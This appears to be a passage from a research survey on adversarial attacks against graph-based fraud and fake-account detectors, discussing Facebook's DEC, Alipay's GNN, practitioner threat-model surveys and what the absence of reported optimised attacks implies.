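An attacker controls how many friend requests its fake account sends, but not how many that account's genuine friends send. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes DEC, a detector that Facebook built around this difference and had by then been running for more than two years.

DEC calculates over 20,000 features for each account from the people, groups, posts and devices within two links of it. These features include averages and percentiles, such as the average age of the friends' accounts. DEC leaves out the account's own features because an attacker can easily change them.

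Suppose a fake account has 40 friends. Thirty are fake accounts about a month old (0.1 years), and ten are genuine accounts with an average age of six years. The average age of all 40 is about 1.6 years. To raise it to four years, the attacker needs 49 more genuine friends. If one person in five accepts, that takes about 245 friend requests. The 196 refusals are also a warning sign that Facebook's other systems can detect.

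Facebook estimates that abusive accounts made up 3.8% of accounts with DEC and would have made up 5.2% without it, a reduction of 27%. DEC caught accounts that other systems had missed. According to Xu and colleagues' presentation, Facebook removed 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most within minutes of registration. Most injection experiments begin after this stage, with new accounts already open and linked to others.

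Before DEC, attackers sometimes adapted to a new detector within hours. Facebook has had no reports of this since DEC launched, and DEC's performance stayed stable in the company's measurements. This is good evidence that the attackers of the time found neighbour features difficult to manipulate, but it comes from Facebook itself and the measurements cover only a month. Facebook's estimates also rely on human reviewers to decide which accounts are abusive, so the estimates would miss any account that deceived both the reviewers and DEC.

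Xu and colleagues consider two ways to attack DEC and offer plausible arguments, but no experimental results, for why each would be difficult. An attacker could create a large group of fake accounts that supply each other's features. The group would look suspicious without links to real users, but any such links would bring in data that the attacker doesn't control. An attacker could also try to get an honest user banned by surrounding them with fake friends. The victim would have to accept several friend requests, because DEC ignores unanswered and rejected ones.

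Facebook also learned that small trials can make a detector look better than it is. If a new detector affects only a few accounts, attackers have no reason to change their behaviour, and its performance may drop after the full launch. Any test on old fraud data has the same problem.

DEC combines the neighbours' data by fixed rules before a model learns from the result, so it is not a graph neural network. The Facebook team was experimenting with GNNs and saw signs that they performed better, but they required much more computation. Bahi observes that the architectures with the best benchmark results are seldom deployed. An attack's success rate against a GCN is therefore a poor estimate of its effect on a system like DEC. False links can affect DEC's averages too, but DEC uses at most 50 neighbours for a feature and draws a new random sample each time it reclassifies an account, so the attacker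 can't know which links it will use.

### How Alipay uses shared devices

The payment service Alipay deployed a graph neural network. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018) report in *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Malicious Account Detection* that the network found tens of thousands of malicious accounts a day on a platform with more than 400 million users.

The graph links accounts to the devices they register or log in with, where "device" includes phone numbers and SIM cards. The method relies on two limits most attackers face. Devices cost money, so an attacker's accounts tend to share them, and campaigns are short, so the accounts tend to be active at the same times.

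The team first tried a simpler method. It linked any two accounts that shared a device, then removed the link if their activity didn't match well enough:

$$x_i^{\top}x_j<\theta.$$

Here $x_i$ lists how active account $i$ was in each hour of the day, and $\theta$ is a threshold. The more accounts remained connected, the more suspicious they were considered. This worked well for the largest groups but missed many malicious accounts in small ones. Groups could also include normal accounts, as in one from Alipay's data with 20 normal accounts and seven malicious ones.

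The GNN learns from the links and the activity together. For each type of device, it adds up the neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them. The sum for a phone with 100 similar accounts is 50 times as large as for a phone with two, while the average stays the same. Adding accounts to the phone therefore strengthens the signal.

An attacker can easily add a device link by logging in on another device, but needs more devices to keep accounts from sharing links. Based on HUMAN's estimate for rented virtual phones, giving each account its own phone raises upkeep from about $12 to $119 per account each month. A detector like Alipay's can therefore make an attack more expensive even if it doesn't catch the attacker.

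It may also help against compromised accounts, because a thief who logs in from their own phone adds a new link that can connect all the victims. The thief could avoid this only by imitating or using the owner's device.

### What practitioners' systems allow

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. It asked whether outsiders could access the training data, the model and its outputs, then compared the answers with what researchers assume for six types of attack, including poisoning and evasion.

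All six types of attack were possible on some of the systems, but participants' systems generally either let outsiders submit queries and see the results or gave them no access. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers can do more than is realistic. Many poisoning studies assume that the attacker can alter too large a share of the training data, and many black-box studies assume too many queries. Participants' knowledge of AI security made no difference to how accessible their systems were.

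The survey covers AI in general, not graphs or fraud detection. Participants were volunteers recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities, so they may not represent the industry. The questions focused on public access, and Grosse and colleagues note that real systems may have other weaknesses.

Marketplaces are probably more exposed than many of the systems in the survey, because they can't operate without data from outsiders. Every customer who posts a review may be adding to the training data. The objection about the share of data applies strongly to Metattack, which changed 5% of all links, but much less to attacks on a single merchant. If a site has ten million reviews, ten fake ones are 0.0001% of the total, but they could be most of the detector's data on a small shop. The objection about queries applies to both kinds of attack if they depend on a long search,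 as GRAPHTEXTACK does.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found that evasion and poisoning occur in practice. But neither term implies an optimised attack. A spammer who rewords an email until it gets past a filter is carrying out an evasion attack.

### What the lack of reported attacks can prove

None of these studies documents a real attacker using an optimised attack against a deployed graph neural network. Researchers ran the optimised attacks on live websites, against simpler recommenders. The evasion that Chen and colleagues found in real traffic was much cruder.

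The absence of public reports is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. The public learns of an attack only if the platform notices it, recognises that the attacker optimised it, and decides to publish. Recognition may be the hardest step, because the platform sees only the fake reviews, not the calculation behind them. The platform also has reasons not to publish, since a public account could teach other fraudsters and worry customers.

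Suppose platforms notice half of these attacks, recognise a fifth of those as optimised, and publish 5% of the ones they recognise. Each attack then has a 0.5% chance of becoming public, and the probability that $n$ independent attacks all remain unknown is

$$P(\text{no public case})=0.995^{\,n}.$$

If there had been 20 attacks, the probability that none became public would be about 90%, so a lack of public reports would be very weak evidence. For 1,000 attacks, the probability would be less than 1%, and a lack of reports would be good evidence that there had been fewer. But these percentages are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If each attack had only a 0.01% chance of becoming public, there would be about a 90% chance that even 1,000 attacks would all remain unknown.

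Attackers may also not have needed optimised attacks. Sellers in the fake-review market got results by paying real customers, and in some benchmark tests random links did a large part of the damage that optimised ones did. A fraudster who can't see the graph or the detector's scores would find it hard to calculate a good attack and might earn little extra from it. In that case, the lack of known attacks would reflect what fraudsters find worthwhile rather than how robust the detectors are.

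A platform could investigate this in its own records by comparing the links that closed fake accounts made with random links those accounts could have made with the same resources. If the real links misled the detector much more, the attackers were either optimising their choices or had learned by trial and error which links work.
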